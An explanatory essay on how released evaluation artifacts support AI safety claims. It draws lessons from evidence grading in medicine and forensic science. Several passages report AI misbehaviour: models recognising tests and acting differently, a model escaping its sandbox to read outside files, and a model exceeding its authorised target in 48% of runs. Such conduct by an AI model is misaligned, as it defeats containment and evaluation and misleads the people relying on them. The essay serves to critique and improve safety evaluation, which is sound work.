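# Which Released Artifacts Can Support Which AI Safety Claims

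## Safety claims and the materials published to support them

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system does, does not or cannot do something harmful, or that it is safe enough to use. Developers make such claims when they release a model, researchers in papers, and outside testers in evaluation reports. A developer's claims usually appear in a system card, also called a model card or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these documents as the public record of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model.

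Most safety claims rest on an evaluation, a test in which evaluators give a model tasks and score its behaviour. Outsiders did not watch the test, so they can check the claim only against the artifacts the evaluator releases afterwards. These may include scores, records of individual runs, prompts, grading rules, code, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Different artifacts support different conclusions, so even a large release can leave a claim as uncertain as before if it lacks the artifacts needed to check that claim.

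### The parts of an evaluation

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical claim in its list of examples: "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench". HarmBench is a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test had 500 prompts and the developer had decided beforehand that 90% was good enough.

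The testers start from a checkpoint, one saved version of the model's weights. Training produces many checkpoints, and the public may use a different one. The testers send the prompts through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a refusal test, the scaffold just passes each request to the model once and stores the reply. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each reply counts as a refusal. If 470 of the 500 replies do, the aggregate score is 94%, and the testers must compare it with the 90% threshold to reach a verdict about safety.

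Changing any of these parts can change the verdict even if the model stays the same. For example, if 25 of the 470 "refusals" open with an apology and then answer the question, a program that searches for apologies still counts them as refusals. A grader that reads the full response does not, so the score falls to 445 out of 500, or 89%, and the model misses its threshold.

The chance of a harmful answer is 6% on a single try, but it rises with the number of attempts. If every retry carried an independent 6% chance, a user who tried ten times would get at least one harmful answer 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Real retries are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, so 46% is probably too high. The 6% figure still understates the risk from a user who keeps trying.

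### What a reader has to ask

A reader has three separate things to check about the 94% figure: whether the test produced the reported result, whether it measures what it is claimed to measure, and whether the result holds for the system people use.

The simplest doubts are about the reported result. The developer may have miscounted, left out runs that crashed, or published only the best of several attempts.

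Measurement is harder, because an accurate number can describe the wrong thing. The apology-counting grader above measures politeness as much as refusal. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. Differences in these rates between systems often come from how each team measured them rather than from how good the attacks were.

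The tested system may also differ from the one in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a made-up submission about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which testers run 2,400 prompts offline on a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do, but it reveals little about how the finished product treats its users. The testers also gave the model no agent scaffold, so a low score might reflect weak elicitation, meaning that they did too little to bring out the model's full abilities. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and that reliable testing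 before release has become harder.

### Five kinds of artifact

An outsider who has only an aggregate score can compare it with the threshold if the developer published the threshold.

A transcript records everything the model was shown, wrote and did in one run. The score doesn't reveal the 25 apologetic answers, but anyone with the transcripts could find them in an afternoon.

Prompts and grading rules let an outsider judge what a test measures. A score of 94% on five hundred blunt requests for bomb-making instructions means less than the same score on five hundred written by people skilled at getting around refusals, because blunt requests are easier to refuse.

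Code here means the scaffold, the grading program and the settings, which let an outsider rerun the test. Weights allow the most checks, since anyone who has them can run, examine and alter the model. For instance, an outsider can retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them.

The five cannot be ranked so that each release includes everything below it. A researcher with the weights but not the prompts can test the model but cannot check the developer's 94%. Having the prompts and code without the weights leaves a researcher dependent on the developer's servers to run the model. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, used models hosted by their developers, and its documentation warns that the availability and behaviour of such models can change over time. If a model's behaviour changes, the published code still runs, but it is no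 longer testing the same model.

### Recomputing, rerunning and replicating

Researchers use "reproducible" for several checks that differ a good deal in strength. Recomputing a result means recalculating it from released data, rerunning it means running the same test again, and replicating it means testing the same claim with a new test.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares safety-trained models with "uncensored" versions. The released files include a script that regenerates the analyses and the paper's tables from the saved runs, without running a model. A separate command runs the models again with five random seeds. The configuration files also record a cryptographic hash of each model file, so anyone rerunning the test can confirm that they have the same weights. To replicate the finding, another team would have to write its own security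 tasks.

A rerun can show that the test came out as reported, but if the grader is bad, the rerun will repeat its mistakes. Replication with new prompts and a new grader checks the measurement better. Neither is evidence about the product in use unless somebody runs the test on that product.

Failed checks also differ in how strongly they count against a claim. If the released data do not add up to the published score, something is wrong with the data, the arithmetic or the description of how the score was calculated. If a rerun gives a different result, the cause may be an undisclosed setting, a changed model or chance. A failed replication is the hardest to interpret. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI agent that attempts to replicate published papers. Faraday failed in several cases where its developers trust the original result, and they do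 not treat any of its failures as evidence against the original research.

Released code may need changes before it runs. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined papers that introduce safety tests for language models. It found usable data for 87% of the papers, but only 39% came with code that ran without modification. For tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, the figure was 33%.

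### How much developers release

The broadest measure of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average score of 40.69. IBM reached 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The 2025 edition is still the latest, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of pretraining disclosure that searched for model reports until late August 2026, takes its 24 indicators from that edition. However, the scores are for flagship models from the first half of 2025, and all of the big laboratories have since moved on to newer ones.

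The average had been 58 in 2024, but the real decline was probably smaller than the scores suggest, because Wan and colleagues made many indicators stricter and only 9 of the 100 carried over unchanged. Some of the decline is real. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The total is a crude measure for readers of safety claims, because companies can also raise it by disclosing water use and organisation charts. A few individual indicators are more relevant. For example, Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the company releases the code and prompts that an outsider would need to rerun it.

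| What the company evaluated | Companies publishing results (of 13) | Companies releasing code and prompts (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks, before release | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of safety mitigations | 3 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell how much of a high capability score comes from memorization.

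Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee transparency about how it was tested. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that release weights score higher on average, yet DeepSeek and Alibaba both release theirs and scored 32 and 26. Anyone can run their models, but how the two companies tested them is mostly unknown.

Individual results are no better documented. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The missing settings were usually the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same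 model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings and the outside parties' entries included 16.6% of them. The collection draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and contributions from users, so it could miss settings that a company mentions only deep in a PDF.

Results from a second party are also scarce. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same metric, scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. System cards sometimes mention outside testers, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they often do so only in general terms and give little detail about the methods.

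Academic work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, may have a similar problem. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited independent verification of its central claim. Independent replications, third-party audits and external red-team studies (organised attempts by outsiders to make the system fail) all counted as verification.

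Navaie found no cases in ten papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8%. For a count of zero in n papers, Navaie's method sets the upper limit at z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. That is fair if "common" means most papers, but the data are compatible with more than one paper in four. Navaie was also the only coder, so nobody has measured how reliable the coding is. In addition, a paper can hardly cite a replication that came out after it. A larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. If it found no cases in 30 papers, the upper limit would drop to about 11%.

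### The claims that matter most

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". They rank five types of result, starting with ordinary machine-learning results such as scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The stakes there are modest, and researchers typically share code, weights and a fixed test set. Capability benchmarks come next, often with public prompts. They find that safety benchmarks usually come with a summary statistic, and red-team findings on weapons with some prose but no protocol. The last type is the conclusion that a model poses no systemic risk, which can shape regulation but, in their judgment, has almost no traceable method behind it.

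The ranking is a judgement rather than a count, and the available counts support it only in part. In the transparency index, far fewer companies publish risk evaluations than capability evaluations. Among those that do publish, 2 of 12 release code and prompts for capability evaluations and 1 of 4 for risk evaluations. These numbers are tiny, but they show no inversion. Reuel and colleagues find the opposite pattern for public benchmarks. Developers are the sole source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks, where independent reporting is more common. Anyone with access to a model can run a public refusal test, but hardly anyone outside the company can run its private test for help with biological weapons. The inversion is therefore most convincing for private tests of dangerous capabilities and the overall verdicts built on them, and less so for safety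 benchmarks in general.

Companies have both safety and commercial reasons to keep those tests secret. The prompts and testing software for a weapons evaluation may be dangerous to publish, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tiers of disclosure instead of full openness. Wan and colleagues suggest a more self-interested motive, because good capability scores help sell a product, whereas published risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

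When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure regime now observable. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied substantially on internal methods for its capability tests, and third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims.

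## How medicine and forensic science grade evidence

Doctors and courts have long had to rely on results they could not check themselves. Medical researchers built formal scales for rating evidence, then found that some trials rated near the top contained invented data. Forensic scientists have argued publicly about a similar problem, because a defendant can ask a judge for the data or software behind a match.

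### Evidence hierarchies and GRADE

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how well their design protects against misleading results. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination used an early one in 1979. It ranked randomised controlled trials first, then cohort and case-control studies, then comparisons between times or places, and expert opinion last. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the groups should start out alike. Cohort studies follow people who got the treatment for some other reason, and who may have been healthier or sicker to begin with than those who didn't.

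A sloppy trial can be worse evidence than a careful cohort study, so GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) uses study design only as a starting point. Researchers began developing GRADE in 2000, and more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, now use or endorse it. Reviewers rate all the evidence on one outcome together, so the same drug can have strong evidence about its effect on symptoms and weak evidence about its effect on deaths.

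GRADE has four levels of certainty. "High" means the reviewers are confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means it is probably close but could be substantially different. "Low" means their confidence in the estimate is limited. "Very low" means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies has traditionally started at low, although newer guidance lets reviewers rate it higher if the researchers dealt well with differences between the groups. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

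- risk of bias, for instance because doctors knew which patients were getting the drug
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question
- imprecision, when there are too few events to pin down the effect
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished

Reviewers usually lower a rating by one level for a serious problem and by two levels for a very serious one. They can also raise a rating, mostly for observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

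*Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, a 2022 review by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical studies, shows how widely the ratings can vary. Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19. All the evidence came from randomised trials, so every outcome started with a high rating. Quality of life among outpatients kept that rating. It was measured in 1,358 people and did not differ between the groups.

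The reviewers lowered the rating for deaths among outpatients to moderate. The risk ratio, which is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, was 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 1.25, so the drug might have halved deaths or increased them by a quarter. For hospital patients, there were only three trials with 230 people, and the interval ran from 0.14 to 2.51. The reviewers rated that evidence very low, even though its point estimate of 0.60 suggested a larger reduction in deaths than the estimate for outpatients.

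None of the five reasons directly covers whether the data are real. Reviewers judge a trial's methods mostly from the paper that describes them, and that paper can describe excellent methods even if the trial was fabricated. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this kind of appraisal assumes the study is genuine.

### What patient-level data revealed

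John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, tested that assumption in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020). He analysed 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement.

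A spreadsheet contains far more data to check than a paper. The typical paper reported about five baseline variables, such as age and height, as ten averages and standard deviations, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, looked for repeated sequences, and recalculated the published results. He counted data as false if he found copied material, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values or wrong calculations, so "false" includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its problems would have led to retraction after publication.

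| | Trials with patient data | Trials without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The table does not isolate the effect of access, because Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019, he asked for spreadsheets only when something had made him suspicious, such as copied text, incredible results or earlier false data from the same authors, and he obtained them for 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began asking routinely for data from the seven countries that submitted the most papers: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024), a follow-up study of the later trials, reports that the journal also asked for data from every trial it had provisionally accepted. Under the new policy,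 Carlisle had spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials.

*Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), an editorial published with the study, calls the 153 trials "a biased, select sample". Some of the gap between 44% and 2% must come from how those trials were selected. The other 373 trials may have had fewer problems, or Carlisle may have missed most of them.

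Carlisle's breakdown by country allows a fairer comparison. In the first period he had spreadsheets for 8 of 47 Chinese trials and found false data in 4 of the 47 (9%). In the second he had them for 48 of 49 and found false data in 23 (47%). In India, trials with false data rose from 1 of 27 to 7 of 17. Unless the papers from these countries became far worse within a year or so, most of that rise came from having the spreadsheets. Some of it could still come from Carlisle's own judgment. He was the only judge, knew where each trial came from, and wonders in the paper whether his growing suspicion of some countries reinforced itself. Ioannidis adds that nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed with him.

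One case that involves no comparison between countries is a trial the journal published in March 2019, which Carlisle had edited through five revisions without spotting a fatal problem. The journal asked for the trial's spreadsheet that same month. The file had 536 rows and 91 columns, and when Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that segments had been copied several times. He spent more than 24 hours on the file, and told Ioannidis that an ordinary spreadsheet took him three hours on average.

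Summary figures alone can sometimes reveal false data in a trial. One paper reported 32 rates, and the number of patients in the numerator was even in every one. If odd and even counts were equally likely, the chance of that would be about one in four billion. But such clear signs are rare. Carlisle had earlier developed a test that checks whether the groups in a trial are too alike or too different to have come from random allocation. In this sample, 61 of the 73 trials with false data would have passed it at the 0.01 threshold that one leading journal had used.

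Finding no errors in a spreadsheet is much weaker evidence than finding some. Ioannidis argues that Carlisle mainly caught crude fabrication, such as large blocks of pasted rows, and would have missed more skilful forgers. Researchers may also have cleaned and altered a dataset many times before sharing it, and the dataset is little help in checking whether they concealed the allocation properly or kept to the visit schedule. AI transcripts have the same weakness if the developer chooses which ones to release or edits them first.

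### The ivermectin reviews

Carlisle could stop some false trials before publication. With ivermectin, reviewers found out afterwards, when doctors and patients had already acted on the results.

Paul Sax, who edited the journal *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, describes in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) how his journal came to publish an analysis of the drug. In early 2021 the researcher Andrew Hill presented a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which ivermectin cut the risk of death by 83%. The researchers who ran the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill directly that their data were sound. Sax invited him to submit the paper. During peer review, new trials reduced the estimated benefit to 56%, which was still highly significant, and the journal published the paper.

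Shortly afterwards, other researchers reported serious problems in an Egyptian trial led by Ahmed Elgazzar. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) lists duplicate data for about 79 participants, some deaths dated before the trial began, and plagiarised passages. The preprint server Research Square withdrew the trial paper in July 2021. Hill offered to retract his analysis and write a new one.

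The new version, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington, 2022), sorted the trials by quality, using raw data where available. The potentially fraudulent trial gave a risk ratio for death of 0.08, which would be a 92% reduction. The trials with a low risk of bias gave 0.96, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.66, so there was no clear effect. The discovery of fake data explains only part of the reversal, because the benefit had also depended on other weak trials, some of which were removed by ordinary quality checks.

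GRADE protected some reviews from unreliable evidence better than others. One 2021 meta-analysis that included Elgazzar's trial pooled 15 trials, found 62% fewer deaths with ivermectin, and rated the evidence as moderate certainty. Cruciani's *Correction* to a different ivermectin review reports that its reviewers had rated the evidence low or very low because most of the trials had a high risk of bias. That rating was more appropriate, but the reviewers had still included Elgazzar's trial. When they submitted their paper in August 2021, they did not know that Research Square had withdrawn the trial.

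Cochrane's reviewers avoided most of the damage from retracted trials partly by luck. Weibel, Popp and colleagues report in *Identifying and managing problematic trials* that most of the trials later retracted had not met the reviewers' inclusion criteria. For example, the criteria excluded comparisons with hydroxychloroquine, which Elgazzar's control group received. The reviewers were still worried enough about the remaining trials to create a separate integrity check for the 2022 update, which they applied before assessing bias.

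The check covers retraction, registration before the first patient joined, ethics approval, whether the author group is plausible, and whether the methods and results are believable. If a question remained open, the reviewers held the trial back and wrote to its authors. They dropped seven of the 14 trials in their previous review, six because the researchers had not registered them in advance and one because it was not randomised. None of these exclusions required proof of fabrication, which is useful when a reviewer has no access to the data. However, the check also excludes honest trials with bad paperwork.

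Registration is also an imperfect sign that a trial is honest. In the *Anaesthesia* sample, Bramley and colleagues found registrations for 33 of the 35 trials with fatal problems and for 162 of the 174 others, which shows that people who fabricate data can still register their trials. The journal considered only registered trials, so these figures don't measure how many bad trials registration had already kept out.

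Removing a fabricated trial does not always change the conclusion. In the prevention review, Hill and colleagues found no significant effect on confirmed infections with Elgazzar's data (p = 0.17) or without it (p = 0.39). For treatment, later evidence is consistent with the corrected result. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a newer meta-analysis, found risk ratios for death of 0.94 in hospital patients and 0.88 in outpatients, neither statistically significant.

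### The Tamiflu trial reports

Outsiders could not read most of the trials of Tamiflu, Roche's brand name for the flu drug oseltamivir. Governments stockpiled the drug in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent more than £400 million on it. In 2006 a Cochrane review concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. That conclusion relied heavily on a 2003 analysis by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten Roche trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in journals.

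In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that nobody at Cochrane had seen the other eight. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, and his colleagues asked Roche for the data. They got only partial reports and withdrew their earlier conclusion about complications. They then spent years working with Peter Doshi and others to get the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts that companies prepare for regulators. These can run to thousands of pages and include the trial protocol and the analysis plan. The European Medicines Agency released some in 2011, and in 2013 Roche agreed to hand over the full reports.

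In the new Cochrane review, published in 2014, Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions, and the evidence on pneumonia was weak because many trials had relied on patients' own reports without confirming the diagnosis. Nausea and vomiting were more common with the drug. Journal articles had room for only a fraction of this information, and most of the trials had no journal article.

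The argument continued after the reports were released. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded by Roche through a research foundation, analysed individual patient data from the company's trials. Among people with confirmed influenza, they found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest infections needing antibiotics. Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone assigned to treatment, partly because they suspected that the drug interfered with the antibody tests used to confirm infection. The two teams therefore disagreed about which patients to count, a question readers could not have examined while the reports were secret. Anyone who releases AI transcripts to settle a dispute can expect similar disagreements.

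### Valid in principle and valid in a case

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods for matching evidence, such as fingerprints, bullets and DNA, to a source. It separated two questions that courts had often treated as one, a distinction that medical grading handles less directly.

Foundational validity concerns the method in general. PCAST required studies that measured how often examiners were wrong when they tried the method on samples whose true source was known. Years of use in court and an examiner's confidence did not count. Validity as applied concerns the particular case. The examiner must be able to use the method reliably, must have done so, and must not claim more than the studies support. The samples in the studies must also resemble the evidence in the case.

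PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. In one FBI study, examiners made six false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. That rate is one in 604, and PCAST's upper confidence bound was one in 306. An examiner in court could therefore cite a tested method, but she would still have to show that she was competent and that the print in the case was not much worse than those in the study.

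PCAST found no such foundation for bite marks, and only one properly designed study for firearms. Prosecutors and the FBI rejected much of the report. Their main scientific objection was that PCAST's standard for acceptable studies was too narrow and that it ignored a large body of other research.

Similarly, an AI refusal test can be sound in principle, but the developer may run it on an early checkpoint or with a grader that miscounts apologies. A paper validating the test would not address either problem.

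### The NIST review of DNA mixtures

DNA from one person is among the strongest evidence in forensic science, but mixtures are harder to interpret. A swab from a door handle may hold DNA from three or four people, some of it in tiny amounts, and the analyst has to work out whether a suspect could be one of them. Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software for this. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did.

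No correct likelihood ratio exists for a particular sample, so laboratories test the software on mixtures they have made themselves. They check whether it gives high ratios for people who contributed DNA and low ones for people who did not. Its performance depends on the number of contributors, the amount of DNA from each, and how much their profiles overlap. If it does well on mixtures with plenty of DNA from two people, a court can infer little about how well it does on a trace of DNA from four.

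The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft review of the field in June 2021. NIST concluded that too little data was publicly available for outsiders to assess independently how reliable mixture interpretation was, including interpretation with this software, and urged laboratories to publish the data from their validation tests. It did not conclude that the methods were unreliable, so a defence lawyer who cites the draft for that conclusion goes too far.

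Laboratories and software developers objected that plenty of evidence already existed, citing peer-reviewed validation studies and the auditors who inspect laboratories' internal tests for accreditation. In 2018, for instance, the developers of the program STRmix and 31 laboratories had reported pooled results on 2,825 mixtures, partly in response to PCAST. Some also raised privacy concerns, since the test mixtures contain real people's genetic profiles.

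Both sides have a point, because they had different readers in mind. An auditor who has seen a laboratory's files may have good reason to trust its results. A defendant's expert examining a three-person DNA mixture needs to know how the software performed on similar mixtures, which a pooled summary may not show. Privacy is a reason to restrict access to the profiles, but not to withhold error rates for each type of mixture. NIST took comments on the draft and issued its final report in December 2024.

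### The dispute over TrueAllele's source code

Even full validation data would not show how the software reaches its answers. A New Jersey appeals court took up that question in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder and used TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, to link him to DNA on items police had recovered. His lawyers asked for the source code so their experts could test the program before the judge decided whether to admit the evidence.

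Cybergenetics replied that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies were the proper way to test it. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, and the company estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take a person eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection, but on strict terms the defence considered unworkable.

The court ordered the prosecution to make the code available under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. One of its reasons was that people outside the developers' teams had found faults in other DNA programs after getting access to their code. Many of the published studies of TrueAllele also had authors with ties to the company.

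The company was right that reading code is a poor way to measure how often the program wrongly implicates someone. Running the program on a thousand test mixtures is a better way. But tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. A validation study might never trigger a rule that discards data under unusual conditions, yet that rule could still determine the outcome of one defendant's case, and an expert with the code could find it.

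### Where the comparison with AI stops

Evidence hierarchies rank studies by their design. A well-designed study can still be hard for outsiders to inspect if its artifacts aren't released. The Tamiflu trials were randomised and mostly double-blind, which put them near the top of any hierarchy, yet for years almost nobody outside the company and the regulators could examine them in full. An AI developer could do the reverse by running a weak test, such as a refusal test made up only of blunt requests, and publishing every transcript so that anyone could verify the score.

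The *Anaesthesia* trials allow a rough check on how far design ratings can substitute for inspection. Bramley and colleagues used a standard Cochrane tool to assess the risk of bias in 62 trials in which earlier checks had found integrity problems. The assessor, who did not know which trials had fatal problems, rated 12 of the 35 fatally flawed trials (34%) at high risk of bias, compared with 12 of the 27 with lesser problems (44%). The groups are too small to conclude that worse trials get better ratings, but the ratings clearly did not distinguish the fatally flawed trials from the rest.

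Patient-level data were available for all 35 of the fatally flawed trials. Using this as evidence for the value of access is partly circular, because a trial whose worst problems are in its spreadsheet can't be classified as fatally flawed without the spreadsheet. The result is better evidence that design ratings miss fabrication than of how common fabrication is in trials without available patient-level data.

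CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996 but gained a separate item on data sharing only in 2025. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers should now state where and how others can get the participant data and statistical code. They also warn against using CONSORT to score a trial's quality. A trial can meet the reporting standard and still have a weak design, and a statement that no data are available still counts as clear reporting.

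Of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues examined, 175 offered no patient data, 28 offered it on request and 6 made it openly available. None provided its code. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes a later effort by the journal *Anaesthesia* to obtain both. From June 2023 to February 2024, an editor emailed the researchers behind each trial sent for peer review to request their patient data and code.

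GRADE raters state a reason each time they lower a rating. This practice would work well for AI safety claims, but readers would have to judge access as well as study design. Access is also more useful in AI than in medicine, because outsiders can repeat a test on a saved checkpoint, with the same prompts or harder ones, if the developer lets them run it. Researchers can't return patients to their condition before a trial and repeat it, so even the best medical dataset only lets others recompute the result.

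## Restating a safety claim so that it can be checked

GRADE reviewers rate one outcome at a time, but statements about AI safety often combine several claims. "The model is safe" may mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, that it has the knowledge but refuses, or that a filter blocks its answer. Each claim needs different evidence, so an assessor must first determine what the developer is claiming.

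### Seven types of claim

| Type | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model once deleted a user's files without permission | One authentic record of the run | Proof that the record is false or that someone misread it |
| Rate | The model refuses 94% of these prompts | A correct count over enough runs | A recount or rerun with a clearly different result |
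| Comparison | The new model gives harmful answers less often than the old one | A difference when both take the same test under the same conditions | No difference, or the opposite one, under the same conditions |
| Absence or bound | The model never does this, or stays below a threshold | Nothing conclusive, though failed attempts by skilled testers support it | One run that does it, or a sound result above the threshold |
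| Cause | The score rose because the model refuses more often | The score changes when testers change only the refusals | The score stays the same when testers remove the refusals |
| Adequacy of a safeguard | The filter stops an attacker who has a week to spend | Skilled attackers fail with at least that much time | An attack that works within a week |
| Fitness for release | The remaining risk is low enough to release the model | Good evidence for every claim it relies on, and a stated standard for acceptable risk | A false supporting claim, or a breach of the standard |

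Causal claims are easy to miss because developers often make them in passing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some biology scores that are much higher than earlier models' scores. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when estimating the most a model could know, and it attributes most of the rise to Astra refusing more often. Someone could test that explanation by giving the same questions to "helpful-only" versions of Astra and its predecessor, which have little or no refusal training. If the helpful-only Astra still scored much higher, refusals would not explain the rise.

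*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. Anyone who claims a safeguard is adequate therefore has to state how skilled an attacker it should withstand, and for how long.

Whether a model is fit for release is partly a value judgement, because how much risk is worth accepting for a useful product cannot be determined from transcripts. Outsiders can still check whether the developer met its own standard.

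### Why one run can prove existence but not absence

One example is enough to prove an existence claim, which is a claim that something happens in at least one run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an external test in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. If the record is accurate, the model can do this, but one incident is weak evidence of how often it would.

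A claim that a model never shows a behaviour covers every possible run, including runs with prompts and scaffolds that don't exist yet. A thousand runs without the behaviour can put an upper bound on how often it occurs under the tested conditions, but users may run the model under different ones.

A score of zero on a test does not prove that a model never shows the behaviour. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but it is a rate on one test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

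Evaluators can still make a good case for a bound if their test is easier than the task they are worried about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example. Suppose that novices with an undergraduate science degree score 60% on a multiple-choice quiz about laboratory troubleshooting. Picking an answer from a list is much easier than rescuing a real experiment, so a model that scores below 60% probably cannot give expert help in the laboratory. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can give such help, because it could do well on the quiz and still be of little use in a real experiment.

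The argument also depends on good elicitation. If the model scored 50% because it stopped early or formatted its answers wrongly, a determined user could fix the problem and get better performance from it.

### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement lists the checkpoint the evaluators tested, the setting, the safeguards that were on and the known uncertainty. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave most of this in a few lines when it reported on GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the developer's biological content filter disabled.

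A scope statement for the invented refusal test from earlier might read:

> The release candidate of 3 March refused 470 of 500 English prompts, with one attempt per prompt, no system prompt and the content filter off. A program graded the replies by looking for apologies, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The public version had two more weeks of training, and nobody has repeated the test on it.

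The 94% now looks less impressive, and a reader knows to ask for the replies, to check the grader, and for a rerun on the public version. Reuel and colleagues also ask developers whether they ran the evaluation on earlier versions and left those results out. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the published result was the only one or the best of several.

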